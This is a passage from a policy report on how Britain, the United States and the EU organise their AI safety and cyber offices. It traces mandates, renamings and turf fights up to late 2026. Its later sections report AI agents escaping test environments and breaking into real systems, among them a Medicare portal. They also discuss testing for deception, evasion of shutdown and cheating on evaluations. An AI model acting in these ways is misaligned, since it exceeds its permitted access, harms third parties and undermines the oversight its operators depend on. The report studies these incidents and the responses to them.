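| Prime minister's office (Israel) | Recruited leaders from the security services | Security chiefs and civil libertarians both objected | Announces attacks it has stopped; critics fear its monitoring | Broad in draft laws, narrower in practice |

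The host seems to matter most for an agency's skill, but the skill column is also the most misleading part of the table. The British government chose GCHQ because it already had the specialists, so skill was at least as much a reason for the choice of host as a result of it. Germany's cipher experts kept their knowledge when they left the intelligence service. A civilian host does not seem to prevent an agency from becoming competent, but a government that starts without specialists may wait years for them.

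Openness depended heavily on the founders' early decisions. Osborne wanted the British centre to feel different from a government department, and Hannigan recalls getting permission for the London building despite some opposition. An intelligence agency deciding alone would probably have kept the work in Cheltenham, GCHQ's main site.

The difference between France and Israel was mostly in what the new agencies' rivals stood to lose. The French armed forces gained offensive cyber work when ANSSI took charge of cyber defence. Israel's security services already did some of the work the new authority was to take over, and they expected to lose more under the law.

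### How much five cases can show

Scholars have described these arrangements more often than they have tested them. Sergei Boeke compared Denmark, the Netherlands, Estonia and the Czech Republic in a 2018 article in the journal *Governance*. He concluded that governments must choose whether to put the national incident team inside or outside the intelligence community, and whether to concentrate expertise in one unit or spread it across sectors. He argued that these choices shape how information flows in a crisis, but he did not measure which arrangement defends a country better.

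Other studies each cover one country. *National Cyber Security Organisation* (Housen-Couriel, 2017) covers Israel and is part of a series by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. *Cyber security in the United Kingdom* (Dalziel, 2012) traces how British cyber organisation developed before the NCSC existed, and links this to a shift in official thinking from threats to risks. Neither study was meant to isolate the effect of a host.

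Excluding ENISA, the comparison covers four agencies and three kinds of host. The countries also differ in their size, enemies, laws and the start dates of their agencies. Any of these could explain a difference attributed to the host in the table. Governments also chose hosts for reasons connected to the outcome, as the British case shows.

Comparing one country before and after a change avoids some of these problems. Britain moved its incident team into GCHQ in 2016. But the government merged several units in the process, and at about the same time it nearly doubled its cyber spending, to £1.9 billion over five years. If British companies got better help after 2016, the money or the merger could be the reason.

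Five cases are enough to disprove a rule that claims to have no exceptions, but not to show how often exceptions occur. The NCSC shows that an office inside an intelligence agency need not be secretive, and Israel shows that placing an office under the prime minister does not always prevent conflict with the intelligence agencies. Martin's account of the NCSC's priorities is the strongest evidence that a host changes what an agency works on, because he describes the mechanism as an insider, but it is one person's recollection.

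An agency that changed hosts while keeping the same staff, budget and legal powers would provide better evidence, but none of the five did so. The BSI took on a new purpose when it left the BND, the British units merged as they moved, and ANSSI has never left the prime minister's secretariat.

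## What the founding texts of AI offices say

In July 2026 the British government broke up its science ministry and moved the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister. This is close to a test of what changing an office's host does by itself, which none of the cyber agencies provided. After five months, it is too early to judge the result. But ministers have redefined the institute's purpose several times since 2023, and American and European officials have written and rewritten the purposes of their own offices. The texts show which dangers each government wanted its office to look for, and when.

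### Britain: adoption, safety, security

The British office began as a way to spread AI. In September 2023 ministers reminded the UK Parliament that they had announced £100 million that year for a taskforce to help the country adopt "the next generation of safe AI". They had just renamed it from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce, to acknowledge that it now evaluated risks to public safety and global security.

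Its chair, Ian Hogarth, gave two examples of such risks in his first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). Models that get better at writing software could increase cyber threats, and models that get better at biology could increase biological ones. Both are examples of misuse, but his partners also worked on other risks. One was ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. Intelligence officials were therefore advising the office 17 months before ministers put "security" in its name. By the end of October, the taskforce had 11 partner organisations, whose subjects included deceptive behaviour by AI (Hogarth, 2023).

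For the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, the UK government chose to concentrate on misuse and loss of control. The paper that founded the institute in the same month, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was broader. Ministers gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and expected it to begin with four kinds of test:

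- whether a model could help an attacker, for example with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons;
- whether it harmed society, for example through biased answers, discrimination or damage to democracy;
- whether people could break its safeguards;
- whether it had abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators, copying itself or adapting when people tried to intervene.

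Ministers also decided that the institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. It would look for research that companies and universities were neglecting. This policy is close to prediction 1, that a new office first claims work nobody else does. Markson (2023) reports in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the science ministry, which housed the institute, kept the taskforce's other main job, finding uses for AI in public services, as policy work outside the institute.

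The Labour government elected in 2024 narrowed the list. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and it did not mention loss of control.

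The government returned to the subject ten days later in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In it, Kyle cited the international safety report that Bengio had led, accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves", and called the institute critical to dealing with them. The press release alone had given the impression that the government had dropped the subject.

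Kyle did cut bias from the office's work, leaving it to other teams in his department. He told Parliament that the new name matched "the priorities they have always focussed on", but the 2023 paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test. Freedom of speech is an odder cut, because the 2023 list had not included it. The nearest items were disinformation and manipulation. Because a minister made these cuts, they don't support prediction 3, that an office drops divisive work of its own accord.

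AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the large AI companies, saw the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. The press release describes a more modest plan to work together on assessing the risks of frontier models. The worry is still reasonable in the longer run, because a partner that uses the assessments can come to decide which ones are done.

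During 2026 ministers wrote much more about control. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament in September that AISI existed partly to help developers strengthen "security and alignment" before they released models. The institute's three original functions did not include alignment, which means that a system pursues what its makers intend. Narayan was responding to AI agents breaking out of test environments that summer, and he described AI that advances faster than the techniques for controlling it as a possible risk to national security. "Security" therefore now covered loss of control, which the word had seemed to exclude in February 2025.

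On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also commits AISI to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. At Burnham's request, AISI published a letter the same day in which it reported "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

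The AI Security Institute's stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which could cover almost any such risk. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute's new host, the Cabinet Office, also leads on AI adoption across the civil service. Separate teams in the science ministry had handled testing and adoption since 2023, and they moved to the Cabinet Office together. Ministers needed no new law to set the institute's mission or make the move.

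### The United States: "demonstrable risks"

The American institute's first aims were broad too. In November 2023 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) wanted it to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study "emerging AI risks". A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists algorithmic discrimination and privacy. The strategy that followed in May 2024 covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). These aims did not list loss of control separately, and it would have come under public safety.

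Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced all this on 3 June 2025 with a statement that turned the institute into CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and gave the centre a list of duties that it still has. NIST now publishes the list under the CAISSI name, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The list confines the office's lead role to "unclassified evaluations", so another agency must lead tests that depend on secret knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers. The office's evaluations must "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the systems of America's adversaries, such as Chinese models, but it has no explicit instruction to look for them in American models.

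President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre the additional task of working with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including malicious hackers, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. This task treats developers as firms that need protection, whereas in loss of control the danger starts inside the developer.

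The newest name, CAISSI, gives the opposite impression. It comes from the president's September order on terminology, which covers only federal agencies (The News International, *Trump's super intelligence rebrand*, 2026). Safety researchers have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that would far outperform people at almost everything, but on the centre's page the term refers to products that companies sell now. Someone new to the centre could easily think that it exists to study the worst case, even though its duties are the same as in June 2025.

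### Two readings of "demonstrable"

There are sensible reasons to focus on "demonstrable risks." An office of about 30 people cannot work on every risk, and if a test shows that a model can write a working exploit, a company can act on that result. Officials who publish only what they can demonstrate are also harder to dismiss, which mattered to an office whose new leaders distrusted its old name. The words "such as" let the office work on risks that the text doesn't list.

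On the other reading, the phrase keeps the office away from dangers that nobody has seen yet. Such a risk may not be demonstrable until it is too late to prevent. The British mission text of 2023 does cover these dangers, because an office that exists to minimise surprise has to study things that have not happened. All three of Lutnick's examples also come from fields where older agencies already know what a disaster looks like.

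Biological weapons are on the list because testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as answering questions that only a trained virologist could. The standard cannot be demonstrated harm, because nobody has caused an epidemic with the help of AI. By the standard of demonstrated ability, some loss-of-control work qualifies as well. Testers can check whether a model lies to its operators or evades an attempt to stop it, and since the escapes of summer 2026 they can point to real incidents.

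The wording permits work on deception but does not require it, and the lack of a requirement probably matters more. A future director could assign five people to cyberattacks and none to deception without violating the mission. If the director did the opposite and the Commerce Secretary objected, they would first argue over the word "demonstrable."

### Executive Order 14409, section by section

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 divided work on frontier models among existing offices without creating a new one. Section 1, which states the order's purpose, contrasts innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and promises to harden computer systems against outside threats. The AI systems themselves appear as assets to protect and as tools for defence.

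Section 2 assigns the defensive work. The Pentagon and an interagency committee defend military and classified networks. CISA, which was losing staff at the time, must speed up the defence of civilian agencies and help provide advanced tools to organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks. The Treasury sets up the clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House budget office looks for existing grants that could pay for research on finding flaws.

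Most of the fight over turf concerned Section 3, which covers the testing of models. It works in steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA (on behalf of the Pentagon) and CISA (on behalf of Homeland Security) develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. While they do so they must consult three others: the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; and the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST.
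3. The director of the NSA decides which models are over the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
4. Developers may ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners.

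The Commerce Secretary therefore helps design the process but, at least on paper, has no say in which models it covers. The text of the order in the Federal Register does not mention CAISI, the only federal office founded to test frontier models. The order does not change CAISI's existing agreements with companies, so the centre could still be useful to the agencies in charge, but its role depends on whether they want its help.

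The threshold also depends only on a model's hacking ability. Section 3 covers a model that finds software flaws as well as the best human experts, even if it does exactly as its users ask. Nothing in the section would alert the government to a mediocre hacker that, in tests, lies to its operators and works around their attempts to switch it off, or to one that could help to design a pathogen.

Sections 4 and 5 give agencies little new turf. Section 4, on prosecutions, mentions AI agents only as tools for criminals. Section 5 provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the clearinghouse, and that the order did not define "covered frontier model". It also saw a shift from AI safety, meaning making systems follow human values, towards protecting systems from outside attack.

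Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion memorandum that does address control. It requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A developer that doesn't supply those agencies could ignore the requirement.

The order fits prediction 2 well, that established agencies fight for what touches their core task. It gives the NSA the decision on models' hacking ability, which is close to the agency's daily work, and assigns responsibility for loss of control to no agency. The order is also good evidence for the secrecy half of prediction 7, since the measurements that decide a model's status are classified.

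### The European Union: systemic risk in a law

The EU AI Office's statute, the AI Act of 2024, gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models and requires the Commission to entrust the work to the office. The office sits inside the Commission's department for digital policy, which also promotes the European technology industry. CAISI's parent department likewise promotes industry, but a commissioner cannot rewrite the office's tasks as Lutnick rewrote CAISI's.

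The Act calls the gravest dangers "systemic risk". These risks are specific to the most capable models, could spread widely, and have "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This standard is looser than "demonstrable" because a regulator may act on harm that it can foresee but has not yet observed.

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it does once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can work out that number before the model is finished. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Developers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

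The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI and CAISI have no comparable powers. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, a year after the duties did.

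The Act raises loss of control in one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is much more direct. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. An early draft also listed large-scale discrimination, but the drafters later took it out of the compulsory group, much as Kyle took bias out of AISI's work.

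Companies that choose not to sign the code must show the AI Office that they meet the Act's duties another way. This makes the code stronger than an ordinary voluntary promise.

The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet put on the market, while the code asks signatories to assess risks over a model's whole life, including its development. The two texts therefore differ on how to treat the kind of loss of control that had occurred by 2026, since all the escapes that Narayan described to the British Parliament arose in testing or development environments.

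### The words compared

| Text | Misuse | Loss of control | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| British founding paper, 2023 | Yes | Yes, one of four test areas | Yes |
| British press release on the renaming, 14 February 2025 | Yes, with more on crime | No | Ruled out |
| Kyle's statement to Parliament, 24 February 2025 | Yes | Yes, as risks "from the models themselves" | Left to other teams |
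| American institute's stated aims, 2023 | Not separately | Not separately | Yes |
| CAISI's mission since June 2025 | Yes: hacking, biology, chemical weapons | Only covert behaviour in adversaries' systems | No |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Hacking only | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Yes | Yes, one of four compulsory risks | Not compulsory |

Both offices were renamed within a year of their founders losing power, and neither had a statute. This is consistent with prediction 5, since a new minister could change an office's purpose by announcing it. Misuse remained in the texts through every change in the table. Loss of control was less secure. The British press release left it out, Kyle restored it ten days later, and ministers gave it much more room after the incidents of summer 2026.

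The evidence is mixed for Prediction 7, that the description of a threat decides who handles it. In Washington, officials described the danger as cybersecurity, and an intelligence agency got the central decision. But models had become good at hacking, so the NSA would have had a strong claim however officials described the danger. In Britain, the word "security" brought the institute closer to the defence laboratory, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre, but the institute stayed in a civilian ministry. The European case is the least informative because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Commission could hardly have given the work to intelligence agencies whatever it called the risk.

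### How much a phrase can bear

The two British texts of February 2025 show most clearly why counting words can mislead. The same minister issued both within ten days, the first for journalists and a security conference and the second for legislators, and only one mentions loss of control. A missing phrase may mean that officials abandoned a subject, or only that a press officer was short of space.

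Wording meant to protect a task can also fail to protect it. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 had a section on preserving the Coast Guard's older duties, but the Coast Guard's spending on environmental protection still fell sharply. None of the British or American mission texts assigns staff or money to a particular risk. The texts also don't show what staff actually work on. The page that limits CAISSI to demonstrable risks links to CAISSI's own research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a subject that belongs under loss of control as much as under anything on Lutnick's list.

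The NSA's case is worse because the most important text, the benchmark, is secret. Outsiders know that it measures hacking ability, but not how high the threshold is or whether the agency looks at anything else in the process.

### Proposals for stronger bodies

Most American proposals would enlarge CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a "CAISI+" with sustained funding and separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. Separate directorates might slow the process in prediction 6, in which work that can be counted crowds out other work, because researchers would not have to compete with testers for posts. The paper cites NIST's encryption standards as a model, but they are a mixed precedent, given the 2013 reports that the NSA had planted a weakness in one of them.

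IFP, a Washington think tank, takes the remit as the AI Action Plan left it, lists the tasks and estimates what it would cost to do them properly. That funding would help an office of 30 people a great deal, but a Commerce Secretary could rewrite the mission of a 300-person centre as easily as Lutnick did in 2025.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) would have established the AI Safety Institute in law, under a title that began with the word "voluntary". The bill got out of committee, but the full Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. Had it become law, Lutnick could not have replaced the institute by announcement, but a later Congress would have had to amend the law to give the institute compulsory powers. Moe would have predicted this limit, since opponents who cannot stop a bill settle for restricting the agency it creates.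 The law would not have guaranteed the institute any staff either. The White House pandemic office, also created by statute, stood empty in 2025.

Other bills would set a duty and leave the choice of office for later. The Congressional Research Service mentions a 2025 bill focused on civil rights that would require evaluation of certain models before companies deploy them, and a 2026 discussion draft on transparency and security testing. The two proposals reflect different views of what could go wrong, and an office put in charge of either would take on its view.

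The most drastic of these proposals is a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, included in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It is the only one of these proposals that justifies the new office by worst-case outcomes from AI. A department would have no parent agency to capture it, and the bill would give it the legal force that CAISI lacks.

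The proposed department would also have many opponents from its first day, including most of the companies whose knowledge it would need. The definition of a precursor trait would be the most contested part of the drafting, because it would determine which existing products became illegal. Departments can also neglect their smaller missions, as FEMA's years in Homeland Security showed, and this one would presumably acquire duties on jobs, schools and fraud alongside the ban. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

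## What the American AI offices have done

The list of duties that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI in June 2025 still stands, but during 2026 officials elsewhere in the government took over several decisions that the list had seemed to leave to CAISI. Documents record some of these changes, but the only evidence for others is what unnamed officials told reporters. The widely repeated claim that CAISI stopped publishing is only partly true.

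### Forty evaluations, a handful of reports

After the renaming, the centre seemed likely to turn from AI safety to speeding AI up, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its first prominent result under the new name came in September 2025, when CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned that censorship in them might pose risks (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). In November it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). A report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026.

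Four days later CAISI announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it soon had to delete the announcement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do without them. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, which suggests that CAISI expected to work alongside the intelligence agencies.

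The centre had completed 40 evaluations and published a handful, so most of its work was private well before anyone told it to stop publishing. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that the office tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results then stalled inside the government.

The Next Web reported that CAISI's staff had to take down the May announcement without learning why. A reporter who opened the page on 11 May got an error message, and the link later led to the centre's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

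The centre also lost two directors. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and pushed him out after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

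### What the June pause stopped

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the new executive order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would keep evaluating models internally. The White House did not confirm or deny the pause. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

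Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, responded to the report by writing to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI had become a trusted partner of the leading laboratories. He also valued CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models because they could steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. He did not object to the NSA's new role, but he wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together and CAISI to publish "to the extent possible".

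On 17 July, three weeks after his letter, CAISI published a new assessment, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026). The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s report, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) at its release. In hacking it was about level with an Anthropic model from February, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to write exploits.

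In July CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly tested a new Moonshot model for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST's list of CAISI's output also includes an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much a model adds to what its user could do without it.

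So for Chinese models the pause lasted about five weeks at most, if it covered them at all. No one could have spotted it from the website alone, because the gap between CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro was longer than the gap between those of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

The published record lacks the May announcement, any assessment of an American frontier model, and coverage of Chinese censorship. CAISI had not published an assessment of an American frontier model under its new name before June either, and outsiders cannot know whether the pause stopped one. Trump's AI Action Plan had asked the centre to test Chinese models for censorship and to publish the results "as appropriate". In August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why the latest evaluations left the subject out, and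 requested an answer by 1 September (Khanna 2026).

CAISI has kept testing American models without publishing the results, according to the *Journal*. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but that is too broad, given the July assessments and the guidance that CAISI helped to write in October.

### Export controls and a framework nobody has seen

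The executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had released a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards that same week. The export rule probably took the models off the American market too because a company that sells access over the internet cannot easily separate its foreign customers from its American ones. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July and that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

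The controls also cut off parts of the NSA from Anthropic's Mythos 5 until the administration lifted them, DiMolfetta reported. Unnamed sources told Axios that the dispute had deepened the quarrel between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Cairncross's head of policy planned to leave. The White House replied that the two men were working closely together.

The episode was awkward for CAISI because the order had just given the main decisions on testing to other agencies, and then another part of its own department showed that it could remove a model from sale within days. CAISI knows how to test models but has no power over them. Export officials have that power, and it is unclear whether CAISI's results influenced how they used it.

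The voluntary scheme in the June order was meant to be the regular route for such decisions. The administration had finished the framework for it by 3 August, according to PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026), which cites Reuters. The White House had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). In early November officials were refusing to share information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Companies outside the talks therefore don't know what joining would commit them to, and the public doesn't know whether CAISI has a part in the scheme.

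### The NSA as tester and customer

In August the White House told the big developers that the NSA's scheme would not cover open-weight models, according to DiMolfetta. Every model CAISI has publicly assessed since mid-2025 is Chinese, and those it has written about in 2026 are open-weight. The models that CAISI still visibly works on are therefore ones that the NSA's scheme leaves out.

When the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, asked that month for access to "all the models", he did not say what kind of access he meant. DiMolfetta points out that access could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving the model early for security tests.

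The NSA has reason to want all three. A June directive required intelligence agencies to give their staff access to the most advanced models without delay. Current and former officials told *The New York Times* that the NSA was already trying out Mythos, both to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency decides which models are dangerous enough at hacking to fall under the scheme, and is also a customer for the models that hack best. There is no evidence that this has distorted a decision, but a customer that needs a model to break into networks has little reason to ask the developer to make it worse at that.

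Anthropic refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, and the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the Pentagon's action. The NSA has its own exceptions and kept using Mythos. Because Anthropic still supplied the NSA despite the dispute, the Commerce officials' warning that spy agencies would scare companies off looks overstated for now.

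### Running CAISI from the White House

Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI around April, according to a senior Commerce official who spoke anonymously to The Information. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the account. If the account is right, Cairncross was already helping to manage CAISI at Lutnick's invitation when he told it to stop publishing in June. That would make the pause less of a turf grab by a rival than it first appeared.

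In October the administration planned to go further and move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Nobody has published their names. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The later request that staff report informally to a White House office is known only from unnamed former officials. Because these accounts describe only a plan and a request, it is unclear how many people have moved.

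In November, CAISI had no permanent director. The acting director also runs all of NIST, so the only senior people who spend much time on what CAISI should do next are at the White House. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on Sunday 4 October. A few days earlier he had hosted AI company executives and said that they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names four members, though there may be others:

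- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who leads it;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

Besides coordinating federal work, they are to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The charter warns against regulatory capture and reportedly sets a 120-day deadline, which would fall at the start of February 2027 if it runs from the announcement.

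*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton's role now extends well beyond intelligence to leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and the group's early direction seems to reflect that background. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group has concentrated on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that this had earned him mostly good reviews in Washington by 19 October.

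Ferguson matters most to that plan because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, and for years it has sued firms that broke privacy promises. It might bring the same kind of case against a developer that signed a safety accord in September and ignored it. That would give the accord some force, but only after something had gone wrong, and only if the promise was specific enough to break. By early November, the administration had not said how it would check compliance with the accord.

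None of the four named members comes from the Commerce Department. The group has no one to test AI unless Clayton draws on the spy agencies he oversees. In its November statement, the White House mentioned the group and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology advisers, but did not answer questions about CAISI.

### Who gained and who lost

| Task | Early 2026 | December 2026 |
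|---|---|---|
| Deciding which unreleased models get special attention | CAISI, by agreement with companies | The NSA's director, for hacking ability only |
| Testing American models before release | CAISI | CAISI, reportedly still at work in private; the NSA wants access |
| Public reports on Chinese models | CAISI | CAISI, without the findings on censorship |
| Handling software flaws that AI finds | CISA, as part of its general work on flaws | The Treasury leads a clearinghouse, with CISA's help |
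| Taking a model off the market | Nobody had done it | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Managing CAISI | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary on paper; by unnamed officials' account, the White House science and cyber directors as well |
| Coordinating AI policy | White House advisers | The Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence |

CISA's loss had less to do with its skill than with Trump's lasting anger over the 2020 election, which a person familiar with his thinking described to Axios in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The Treasury's gain is harder to explain by expertise. Banks are among the most likely targets of AI-assisted hacking, but Bessent's standing with the president probably mattered more.

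The Commerce Department gained power over AI companies during the year, while CAISI, its testing office, lost influence. Both trends could continue, since a department that can stop a sale doesn't need a public report to justify doing so.

### Is anyone responsible for loss of control?

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). One of its agents got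 into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Australia's government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its ten voluntary practices include technical controls, monitoring, shutting down unwanted activity, keeping evidence, notifying the government and informing the public.

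The guidance also defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that get around the limits its operator set or weaken human oversight. This is the clearest statement so far of what the government thinks loss of control looks like on a small scale. For example, it would be a control incident if a company asked an agent to look for flaws in a copy of the company's network, and the agent found a way out and broke into a supplier's server. If an outsider had tricked the agent into doing this, it would be an ordinary attack.

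CAISI, the NSA and CISA therefore now share a subject that none of them had claimed before. But they treat it as a kind of cybersecurity, and the document builds on existing advice about network break-ins. That approach suits the part of the problem that comes after an agent gets out. In practice nine, the agencies ask companies to tell the government. This is useful, but the Medicare case shows how long a company can take to do so when nobody can compel it.

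Nobody in the government has the job of finding out why the models behaved as they did. The fullest explanation of the four Anthropic cases comes from Anthropic. To its credit, the company judged its own models misaligned, but it also trained them, and in aviation a plane maker takes part in a crash inquiry without running it.

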